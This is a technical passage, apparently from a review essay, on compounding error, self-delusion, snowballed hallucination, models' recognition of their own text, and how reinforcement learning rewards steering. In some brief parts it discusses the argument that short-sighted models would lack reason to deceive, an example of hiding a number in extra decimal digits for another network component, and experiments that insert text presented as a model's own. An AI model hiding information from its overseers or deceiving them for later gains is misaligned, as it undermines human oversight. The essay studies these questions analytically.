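With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations, a $\delta$ of 1% and a single pass-or-fail score for each run, the shortfall is at most 1.5 percentage points, whether runs last 100 steps or 100,000.

The quadratic bound remains correct, but it is loose. If the learner would make fifty mistakes on one demonstration, the bound counts each as a possible first departure from the expert's behavior, although a run can have only one. Foster and colleagues instead use the probability that the learner and expert differ at least once in a run. Until they first differ, they are in the same states, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control, and a bound on it from the expert's runs applies unchanged to the learner's.

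How the shortfall grows with length depends on the reward and how the policy is built. For a deterministic expert and a fixed number of demonstrations, the bounds grow as follows.

| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole run | no growth | proportional to $T$ |
| Up to one point per step | proportional to $T$ | proportional to $T^2$ |

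A language model belongs in the middle column because the same network produces every token. Growth in proportion to $T$ is unsurprising when each step is worth one point, because a longer run has more points to lose.

Human writers do not always choose the same next word, though. When an expert's choices are random, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed still doesn't depend on the run's length $T$ if each run gets a single score, but it may have to grow with $T^2$ if each step is worth a point. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case, even an interactive one such as DAgger, in which the expert labels the learner's own attempts.

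### Recoverable and unrecoverable mistakes

The worst case improves if mistakes are easy to correct. The *recoverability parameter* $\mu$ is Ross and colleagues' $u$ expressed in reward. It is the most future reward that can be lost by departing once from the expert's policy if the expert then takes over.

Suppose a program copies 100 entries from a list into a form and earns a point for each. In one version, a typing mistake spoils one entry and the expert can carry on with the next, so $\mu$ is 1. In another, a wrong command at the start deletes the only copy of the list. The expert then can't earn any of the 100 points, so $\mu$ is 100.

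The bound for random experts contains a variance term that is at most the smaller of $\mu^2T$ and $R^2$. (Strictly, $\mu$ here must also count actions that turn out better than the expert's.) This limit is 100 for the task with typing mistakes and 10,000 for the task with the deletable list. The number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the variance term, so the second task may need 100 times as many. Recoverability is a property of the task and the expert, so a high $\mu$ shows how much damage the ruinous mistake would do, not whether the learner will ever make it.

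The experiments support the theory, with one complication. As runs grew from 50 to 500 steps, the shortfall hardly changed for a simulated walking figure and fell slightly in the Atari game Beamrider. The complication came from the only language task, in which a small GPT-2-style network had to learn from another how to close a string of brackets in the right order. With the same number of demonstrations, it did worse when the answer was longer.

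Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer strings require a more complicated policy and therefore a larger set $\Pi$. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights rose with length. The explanation is reasonable, but it means we can predict little from the theorem about a new task until we know how the task's complexity grows. A long proof or software project probably resembles the brackets more than the walking figure, since the writer has to keep track of more as the work goes on.

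### When the model cannot represent its source

Realisability is the hardest of these assumptions to accept for language. No model of limited size is likely to reproduce exactly the distribution of all text on the internet. The technical term for this is *misspecification*, and Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examine its consequences. (Foster and Block worked on both papers.)

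Training with log loss can select a worse model even when a better one is available. If the best candidate is at a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the source, training may return a model whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2T$, capped at the maximum, where $T$ is the sequence length. The error can therefore grow with length again, even with unlimited data.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Documents are 1,000 tokens long. Model A is exactly right except on one document in 10,000, where it gives every token half the probability it should. Its log loss from this error is 1,000 × ln 2 = 693 on such a document, or 0.069 averaged over all documents. Model B is very slightly wrong at every token of every document, which adds an average of 0.05 per document. B therefore has the lower log loss, but A's squared Hellinger distance from the source is at most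 0.0002, while B's is about 0.025, more than a hundred times as large. This is because log loss adds up all thousand errors in each bad document, while the distance between whole sequences can count that document only once.

Foster and colleagues had found that misspecification doesn't make the guarantee worsen with length if the best candidate is close to the source in χ²-divergence. This divergence becomes enormous when a model gives far too little probability to something the source produces. Model A is very far from the source by this measure, because it makes the odd documents $2^{1000}$ times too improbable.

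Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether a better loss would solve the problem. They use an *approximation ratio*, the factor by which the trained model's squared distance may exceed that of the best candidate. They prove that, in the worst case, this ratio grows at least in proportion to $T$ for any method that adds up separate losses for each token, a result they call the *next-token prediction barrier*. The learner in the proof already knows the source exactly, so more data cannot help. For a quality score between 0 and 1, the possible drop in the score depends on the square root of the ratio, so it grows with $\sqrt{T}$.

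The barrier limits training objectives. A model that writes one token at a time can still be good, because the good candidate in $\Pi$ is such a model, and a different training method could find it. Rohatgi and colleagues describe one such method, the ρ-estimator, which compares candidates on whole sequences and caps how much any sequence can count. Its ratio stays constant however long the text is.

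The method is impractical for large models because it has to test each candidate against its strongest competitor. For a simple class of models with fixed features, there is a proof, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can make the ratio grow more slowly than every power of $T$. This result does not rule out growth like $\sqrt{T}$. With a vocabulary of two tokens, extra computation can divide the ratio by any chosen constant.

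The example behind the barrier is odd. Its policies have separate parameters for each position, unlike a transformer, the kind of network used in current language models. The best candidate is also within $2^{-T}$ of the source. At $T = 100$ tokens, multiplying that distance by 100 still leaves less than $10^{-28}$, which is too small to notice. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a stronger example as an open problem. Their result about ordinary log loss is more worrying in practice, because it doesn't depend on such tiny errors.

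### From the theorems to deployed models

These results show that token-by-token generation doesn't make compounding unavoidable. LeCun's formula assumes that the error rate per token stays fixed as the text gets longer. In the realisable case, the chance of at least one departure in a whole run stays fixed instead, so the average chance of a first departure at any given token must fall as runs get longer, to roughly a tenth when the run is ten times as long.

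The extra information comes from the demonstrations, because $n$ counts complete runs. Ten thousand runs of 100,000 steps contain a thousand times as much text as ten thousand runs of 100 steps. A developer with many short answers but only a few records of week-long projects has a large $n$ for the answers and a small $n$ for the projects. The theorem does not guarantee that skill learned on short texts will carry over to long ones.

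The bounds also don't give useful numbers for a large network. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion. The bound for a deterministic expert would then guarantee nothing until there were about 89 billion full-length demonstrations. Real networks learn from far less data than this calculation suggests they need, so the theorem is better evidence about how error can scale with length than about how large the error is.

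Even a perfect imitation would copy the source's mistakes. The guarantees also apply only to a model that samples from the distribution it learned, and greedy decoding produces a different distribution. Reinforcement learning takes a model further from the setting of these papers, because the model is no longer trained to match a source. Neither the guarantee against compounding nor the barrier applies directly to a current reasoning model, and only experiments on the model's own text can show how its errors grow.

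## The case that models mistake their own words for evidence

The guarantees for imitation assume that the learner sees everything the expert's choices depended on. Text seldom meets this condition. A restaurant reviewer has eaten at the restaurant, and someone who writes a proof may have tried three others on scrap paper, but the reader sees only the finished text. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can predict what such writers write perfectly and still draw false conclusions once it starts generating its own text.

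### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two closed boxes, one with a prize inside and one with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and opens that box. Let $\theta$ be the number of the prize box, which is 1 in half of the games and 2 in the other half, and let $a$ be the number of the box the expert opens. A model learns from records of many games, which list the opened box and its contents but not $\theta$.

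As a predictor, this model is faultless. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{P(a=1\mid\theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(a=1\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}=\frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12}=1.$$

The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and the prize is always there.

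Now suppose the model plays in the expert's place. It picks box 1 at random, and "box 1" goes into its context. The context is the same as if the expert had picked box 1, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, even though a random pick finds the frog half the time. This error is called *self-delusion*, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about a fact it never observed.

The position of the prize is a *confounder*, a hidden factor that influences two things and so makes one informative about the other. It determined both which box the expert opened and what was in that box. A random pick doesn't depend on where the prize is, but the model still makes its prediction as if it did.

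Causal inference has a notation for an action that somebody sets from outside, whatever would normally have caused it. The *do-operator* marks the action as $do(a)$, and its probability then no longer depends on $\theta$. With a random pick, both values of $P(a=1\mid\theta)$ become one half:

$$P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1))=\frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}=\tfrac12 .$$

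The probability of a prize is then

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a=1))=\sum_{\theta}P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a=1)\,P(\theta)=1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12 .$$

The contents of the opened box still count as evidence, so the model can learn from the results of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them. Ortega and colleagues compare this to how the brain sends a copy of each movement command to its sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

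Feedback doesn't always correct the delusion. In a longer example, the model plays five slot machines for twenty rounds. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss alone makes machine 3 a third as likely as any other machine to be the best. But if the model also counts its own pick as an expert's, that multiplies the ratio by six, making machine 3 twice as likely as any other. The probability that machine 3 is the best then rises from 20% to 33% after a loss, when it should fall to about 8%.

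In one of the three runs where the model treated its picks as evidence, it chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although the machine paid out only five times. It also settled on a wrong machine in another of these runs. In all three runs where the model treated its picks as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine.

### Expecting bad moves from oneself

Douglas and colleagues give a stock-trading example of the same fault. An expert with private information buys before the price rises and sells before it falls, so every trade makes a profit. A model that learns from these trades but lacks the private information predicts that any trade it makes will be profitable, though only half of them are.

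They then describe a related fault, in which the hidden factor is the policy that will choose the later moves. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. The model is trained on records of players who choose at random, and each record begins with a label for whether the player won. To make the model play well, the experimenter sets this label to "won" and lets the model predict the moves.

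A random player who opens with a diamond has a one in four chance of choosing two more. Among winners, the share who opened with a diamond is therefore

$$P(\diamondsuit\mid\text{win})=\frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac14}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac14+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}=\tfrac13 ,$$

and the other two thirds opened with a heart. The model copies these proportions, so it usually opens with a heart and wins two thirds of its games. It could win all of them, because after a diamond it always plays two more, as every winner in the data who opened with a diamond did. It chooses its opening as if a random player were going to make the remaining moves. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. It makes a model avoid plans that need several good moves in a row, even if it would make those moves.

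### Why more of the same data does not help

If the developers of the box-opening model recorded another million games by the expert, the opened box would contain the prize in every one. The prediction that a prize follows a pick is correct for these data, so a larger model trained on more of them would only learn it more exactly. According to Ortega and colleagues, the problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence, because the frequencies would still come from someone who knew where the prize was. Compounding error, by contrast, shrinks as a model imitates the source of its data more closely.

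Different data can help. Ortega and colleagues propose that an expert who knows $\theta$ should watch the model play and reveal at each step what they would have done. This resembles DAgger, which becomes less useful as the imitation becomes exact, but here even an exact imitator needs the expert. Such an expert is rarely available, and recordings can't replace one because a recording stops being usable once the model makes a different move.

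Douglas and colleagues show that retraining a model on its own actions also works, without an expert, as long as the new data include the real results. If the box-opening model plays a thousand games, about half will end with a frog whichever box it picks. A model trained on these games learns the correct probability of one half. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's guesses enter its training data without the real results, training only confirms the guesses.

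For predictor-policy incoherence, the procedure is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, train on those and repeat. Douglas and colleagues' proof that this leads to the best policy covers finite decision processes with a win-or-lose reward, and it requires every action to start with some probability above zero. In the card game, the odds of opening with a diamond double each time. They are 1 to 2 after the first round of selection, 1 to 1 after the second and 256 to 1 after the tenth. (Whether on-policy training cures language models more generally is the subject of a later section.)

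Douglas and colleagues tested the fix for self-delusion on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had random settings that only the expert players knew. A small transformer learned from the experts' games, in which the lock always opened within 15 moves. They then trained it further on its own games, with the failures labelled.

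| Model | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on experts' games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Trained further on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained from scratch on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

The delusion measure is the KL divergence between the model's probability that the lock will open and the true probability. A score of 1.3863, or ln 4, means the model assigns probability 1 to something whose true probability is one in four. Retraining cut the measure to about an eighth of its earlier value, but the model opened hardly any more locks. It had mostly stopped predicting success, but had not learned to search the 32 possible settings of the five unknown switches. Training on experts still helped, since the model trained on random play opened almost no locks.

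A second experiment used noughts and crosses. When the model went first, two rounds of retraining raised its average score against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63, so play improved without a steady fall in incoherence, which the theory guarantees only in the limit. Neither experiment used a language model trained on ordinary text, which Douglas and colleagues leave to future work.

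### From boxes to sentences

In language, the hidden factor is whatever a writer knew but didn't write down. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that answers a question about a research paper without knowing who wrote it, and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author have usually checked, so text that names Maxwell tends to continue as if Maxwell were the author. The model continues its own answer the same way.

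This answer may be fine as text. If the paper is unpublished and any name is plausible, a perfect imitation of human writing would also pick a name and stick to it. A guarantee that the model's output matches the source doesn't rule out self-delusion, because the model can write what an informed writer might have written without having that writer's information.

In principle, the correction is the same as for the boxes. When the model infers what lies behind a text, it should leave out the probabilities of the words it wrote itself and keep those of the words others wrote. The correction makes no difference if the prompt settles the matter, for instance by including the paper's title page. It matters most when the prompt is ambiguous and the model can't look anything up.

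In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this on ChatGPT and GPT-4, using 500 yes-or-no questions for each of three tasks. The model had to decide whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, whether a US state had ever had a senator who attended a given college, or whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. The right answer was always yes for the first task and no for the other two, so the model would have to make a specific false claim to support a wrong answer.

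A transformer can't work out such answers in the computation for a single token. Yet GPT-4 began 96% of its replies with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98% that way, before giving an explanation. When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and offered the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. In a new session, it correctly said that 9,677 is not divisible by 13. Zhang and colleagues use the term *snowballed hallucination* for a false claim that a model makes to support an earlier error but rejects when asked about it separately.

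| Task | ChatGPT, wrong answers | ChatGPT, own false claims rejected | GPT-4, wrong answers | GPT-4, own false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |

On average, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Because a prime has no proper factors, a model inclined to answer "no" would score well on the prime-number checks without doing any arithmetic. This weakness in the test can't explain ChatGPT's 37% on those checks, but it could have raised GPT-4's 93%. The high error rates also come partly from a preference for the wrong answer, since random guessing would have been wrong only half the time.

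Raising the temperature made little difference, but asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced their errors. GPT-4's error rate fell to 4% on flights, 7% on primes and zero on senators, and ChatGPT's fell to 28%, 0.4% and zero. Reasoning models now think step by step by default, so they no longer have to justify an answer guessed in one token. But they can still guess within the reasoning. In one reasoning step, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when there were two, and then made up the third. In a new session, it recognised that this flight didn't exist.

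These results fit the account by Ortega and colleagues, but they also fit other explanations. Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to exposure bias and training that rewards continuations consistent with the context. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the association between the words in the context and the false continuation. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer anything about an informed writer. An experiment to distinguish these accounts would have to attribute the same statement in the context to different authors.

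*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) comes closer to such an experiment. It compares how often models correct an error in their own output with how often they correct the same error in text from outside. The shortfall on their own output, which the paper calls the self-correction blind spot, was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. It suggests reviewing work in a new session for this reason, but did not measure the blind spot.

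If models simply failed to register who had written a statement, it shouldn't matter where the error appears. The blind spot suggests that models do respond to the difference but are less critical of their own text. (Text from a user may also look more like a request for checking.)

A model shouldn't ignore all of its own text, though. If it has worked out in writing that 17 × 23 is 391, it has good reason to use 391 later, because the written steps carried out a computation it might not manage in a single token. The pick in the box example carried no information only because it was random. A model therefore needs to distinguish its own words from other text, and the results it worked out from its guesses.

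### Recognising one's own text

Markers separate the messages in a conversation, so training could in principle teach a model to treat the text after its own role marker differently, without a separate "intervened" version of every token. It is less clear whether models can recognise their own writing without the marker, and most do badly when researchers simply ask them.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) collected texts from ten models and asked each model which of the ten had written each text. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. Most models never named themselves. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 ruled itself out because it assumed that GPT-5 hadn't been released.

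*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) found much the same for code. When five models saw one program at a time and had to say whether it was theirs, their accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where chance is 50%. Some models seemed to do much better when they had to pick their own program from a pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, but only 32% of the time against GPT-5. Mostly the models were choosing the longer and better documented program. When Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and standardised names, ten of twelve results fell to chance. A trained classifier could still tell most of the pairs apart, so the programs still contained signs of which model wrote them, but the models didn't use them.

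Some earlier results were more positive. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work in which the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 recognised its own text on several tasks, while the base model did poorly. Barkhordar and Thapa note that this ability largely disappears when the texts are the same length.

Inserted replies are a different test, because the context also contains the question that the model would have answered. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first found everyday choices that a model made consistently, such as preferring independent games to blockbusters. They then inserted text that argued for the other option, presented it as the model's own, and asked the model whether somebody else had written any of its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the method,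 and never attributed its own text to somebody else. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

Models rarely remarked on an insertion without being asked. When Wang and colleagues told them just to continue a conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever pointed out a replaced reply. Some successful detections also relied on accidental clues. In one test, the software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason to disown the messages, and its answers changed considerably without the tags.

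A model may respond to its own text without being able to say that it wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of five chat models' predictions as they read their own and each other's answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, this held even without the assistant marker, and adding the marker lowered entropy further. The base version of the model did not show this effect. In OLMo 3, another model family, the effect appeared after instruction tuning, but only when the text followed the assistant marker. Later preference training extended it to text without the marker.

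A model that has lower entropy on its own text is responding to authorship, but it may still draw the wrong conclusion, because a self-deluded model would also become more certain after reading its own guess. To avoid this delusion, a model has to recognise the guess as its own and give it less weight as evidence.

Some evidence suggests that models can compare what they said with what they were about to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, experimented on the company's Claude models. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and name a word that came to mind, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Asked afterwards, the model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey added the internal activity pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced answer, the model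 often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern for a different word, or adding the right pattern only after the answer, did not have the same effect.

So the model's judgement depended partly on a stored trace of its earlier processing, not only on how plausible the word looked. Lindsey describes these abilities as "highly unreliable", and they were strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama. They asked it to think of a food, forced its answer to begin with "Haggis is", then asked whether somebody else had supplied those words. Llama usually detected the insertion, but not after they replaced its stored representation of the original request with that of a request to describe haggis.

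In a related experiment on large open models, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that the models could detect an added pattern without reliably identifying it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things. A model may therefore detect that something is wrong more easily than it can identify what it had been going to say.

G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose own text alternates with long tool results. An agent's earlier words can also return to its context in a file or summary, with no role marker to identify them as its own. The agent may then rely on a false note it wrote as readily as on any other document.

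## The case that reward teaches a model to shape its own context

A model's own text can also make its later work easier. A clear plan at the start of a long answer helps with the rest of it, and a well-chosen first search brings useful files into the context. *Steering* means choosing text because of its effect on what the model will write later and on the reward that follows. Unlike teacher forcing, reinforcement learning teaches steering directly, because it makes an opening more probable when that opening leads to a good ending.

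### Credit for what comes later

Training adjusts a model's parameters, $\theta$, in small steps along a gradient, the direction in which some quantity rises fastest. Under teacher forcing, each step follows

$$-\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Because the data fix the prefixes, giving more probability to one opening doesn't change which later tokens the model has to predict.

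Suppose 30% of human texts open with A and 70% with B, and the rest of the text adds 10 units of log loss after A but 50 after B. The rest then adds an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 50 = 38 units, whatever probability the model gives A. A model that wrote A more than 30% of the time would have easier text to continue, but training doesn't reward that, and its loss on the openings would rise.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole text $y$ in reply to a prompt $x$, and the text receives a reward $r(y)$. The quantity to maximise is the average reward, $J=\sum_y P_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)$. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product rule into a sum, so

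$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}\left[\,r(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right].$$

The terms in the sum have the same form as before, but now the model wrote the tokens, and the reward for the whole text multiplies every term. The first token gets credit for everything that followed it. This credit is crude in a single text, because a pointless word in a successful answer also becomes more probable. Over many texts, the change in a token's probability depends on how the average reward after it compares with the average after its alternatives, so the pointless word loses its advantage.

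Now let a model that writes programs open with approach A 30% of the time and approach B 70% of the time. An outside test then passes 90% of the programs that open with A and 50% of those that open with B. A pass earns a reward of 1. If $p$ is the probability of A, the average reward is

$$J=0.9p+0.5(1-p)=0.5+0.4p,$$

which is 0.62 at the start and highest at $p=1$. Training on reward alone therefore ends with A every time. Teacher forcing on human programs with the same 30% share of A would leave the model at 30%, however the tests turned out.

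A developer could also sample answers, keep the ones that passed and train on those with teacher forcing. Out of 100 answers, 27 open with A and pass, and 35 open with B and pass, so A opens 27/62, or 43.5%, of the passing answers. This is conditioning on success, the same step that Douglas and colleagues repeated in their card game. Each repetition multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so seven rounds would raise A's share to 96%.

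### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy under $J$ puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Such a model would always write the same thing, which few developers want. Korbak et al. call this *distribution collapse*, and cite work on translation, summarisation and code generation in which rewarded models became less fluent and less varied.

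The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The trained model $\pi$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of KL divergence. The best solution is a *tilted distribution*,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates it for whole runs of an agent. Substituting $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}=Z\,\pi^*(y)$ into the objective turns it into $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part is constant, and the second is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

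In the example, with $\beta=0.1$, the odds of A become

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times e^{(0.9-0.5)/0.1}=0.43\times 54.6=23.4,$$

which is a probability of about 96%.

| Training | Probability of A | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 62% |
| One round of conditioning on a pass | 43.5% | 67% |
| Reward with a KL penalty of 0.1 | 96% | 88% |
| Reward alone | 100% | 90% |

The calculation has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior odds by the strength of the evidence. A single pass multiplies the odds of A by 1.8. The penalty of 0.1 multiplies them by 54.6, about as much as seven successive passes. A penalty of 0.68 would give the same 43.5% as conditioning.

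Korbak and colleagues interpret training with a reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model as Bayesian inference. The original model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. In this view, the trained model writes what the original would have written, given that the text scores well. Two texts with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities, and a text that the original model could never write stays impossible. Korbak and colleagues add that reward without the penalty leads to collapse, while a method that approaches a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning gets comparable results. They conclude that matching a distribution explains the success of this training better than maximising reward does.

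The inference reading doesn't remove steering, though. Let $V(\cdot)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the original model's continuations of a prefix. The tilted distribution then gives the next token the probability

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid y_{<t})=\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}.$$

A token gains probability if it leads to better continuations than average. Calling this inference or goal pursuit doesn't change what text to expect from a fully trained model. As $\beta$ shrinks, that text comes closer to pure maximisation.

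Real training also follows the formula only loosely. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the original. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain how reward grew with that distance in earlier experiments, and that it gives developers little guidance on choosing settings.

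An agent doesn't write its own test results, so the correct calculation tilts by the average pass rate after each opening, as above. If we tilted complete records, test results included, A would get 43.5% and nearly every test would pass, because the calculation would change the test as well as the model.

But suppose passing depends only on what the model itself writes later, and the original model happens to write a good continuation 90% of the time after A and 50% after B. Then 43.5% is the right answer. The trained model can learn to finish well after either opening, so it has little to gain from changing the opening. Reward therefore favours steering most where early text decides something that the model can't put right later. (A real network may also find it easier to change its opening than to learn the harder continuation.)

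### Three meanings of short-sightedness

AI safety researchers have debated whether language models are *myopic*, or short-sighted, because a myopic system would have no reason to deceive people now for later gains. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of the word.

Language models consider the future, since predicting a chess player's next move requires some thought about the replies to it. Transformers also do some computation that helps predict tokens beyond the next one. The computation at later positions reads the hidden states, the network's internal activity, at earlier ones, and training adjusts those earlier states to be useful later. But a model could still be myopic by ignoring the effects of its own output. janus calls this *consequence-blindness* and argues that teacher forcing on human text trains models toward it, because the text existed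 before the model predicted anything.

In a comment on janus's post, Caspar Oesterheld gives an example that distinguishes useful hidden states from useful visible text. One part of a network has to write the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and another part has to write the eleventh, 89, but is too weak to calculate it alone. The first part could help by writing 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, so that the second part only has to add 55 and 34. Teacher forcing doesn't encourage this trick, because during training the second part reads the true 55 from the data, and the extra digits make the first part's answer less accurate.

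In the same example, an earlier component that both parts share learns to support both predictions. If its capacity is limited, it may give up some accuracy on the first number to improve the second. David Krueger asked whether a model with unlimited capacity would also do this, and Oesterheld answered that it would not.

A model can produce text that looks like steering even if its training target doesn't depend on the consequences of its outputs. People plan ahead when they write, so a model that predicts them well will write openings that prepare for endings. A reader of *Steering Behaviour*, a post about testing language models for myopia, gives the example of a prompt that introduces a dialogue in which an AI never says anything offensive. An ordinary predictor would avoid tokens likely to lead to an offensive remark, because those tokens fit the description badly, so it would look far-sighted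 to anyone who saw only the output.

janus adds two further reservations. Training with a myopic target may produce a model that isn't myopic, and the argument for consequence-blindness partly breaks down once the training data contain text from language models. What a model should predict when the author may be a version of itself is unclear.

### Preparing hidden states

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much transformers prepare for later positions. Let $\theta_i$ be the copy of the parameters in use at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ the loss at position $j$. The full teacher-forcing gradient is then

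$$\nabla_\theta\ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

The terms with $j>i$ reward computation at one position for helping a later prediction. They might lead a model to store information it doesn't need yet, which Wu and colleagues call *pre-caching*. The alternative is *breadcrumbs*, where information that is useful now also happens to be useful later. To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained models without the terms for later positions and compared the losses.

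The first experiment used a task that should require pre-caching. A two-layer network reads random numbers and, in the purest version of the task, must always output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the last ten. The network can easily compute one sine at each position and add up the stored values, but computing all ten at once is very hard. Ordinary training gave a loss of 0.0074. Training without the gradient terms from later positions' losses gave 1.26, no better than always answering zero.

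On natural text the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 without the later terms, which is about 13% more perplexity. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the model kept most of the benefit of context without deliberate preparation. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, but they found more pre-caching in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. janus also reports that the gap grew with model size in informal experiments on models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures.

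Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later found a larger gap in very small models. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, they trained tiny transformers on simple children's stories, and blocking the later terms raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. This gap is six times that of GPT-2, so it must depend on more than model size.

Much of this preparation is closer to bookkeeping than to planning. In one artificial task, the model has to find which token most often follows "A". It must mark each position where the previous token was "A", even though the mark doesn't help predict the next token. Neither of the model's two layers can do the task alone, and the model never learned it without the later terms.

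Rofin and colleagues also studied Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They trained a simple readout on the model's hidden states to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The readout relied more on features that mattered for the next token than on those that mattered mainly for later positions. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation of why researchers can read upcoming tokens from a hidden state.

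Hidden states seem to hold information about more distant tokens on some tasks than on others. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that when the model generated strings from a formal grammar, the computation before an output mostly held information about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, it also held a good deal of information about much later tokens.

None of these experiments tests steering. A model can prepare its hidden states for the next hundred tokens and still choose each visible token with the frequency it has in human text. Reinforcement learning also gives the model credit for its choice of visible tokens. A model that already represents where a text is heading may learn steering more quickly, but these studies used teacher forcing, so they can't show whether it does.

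### Prediction as a form of action

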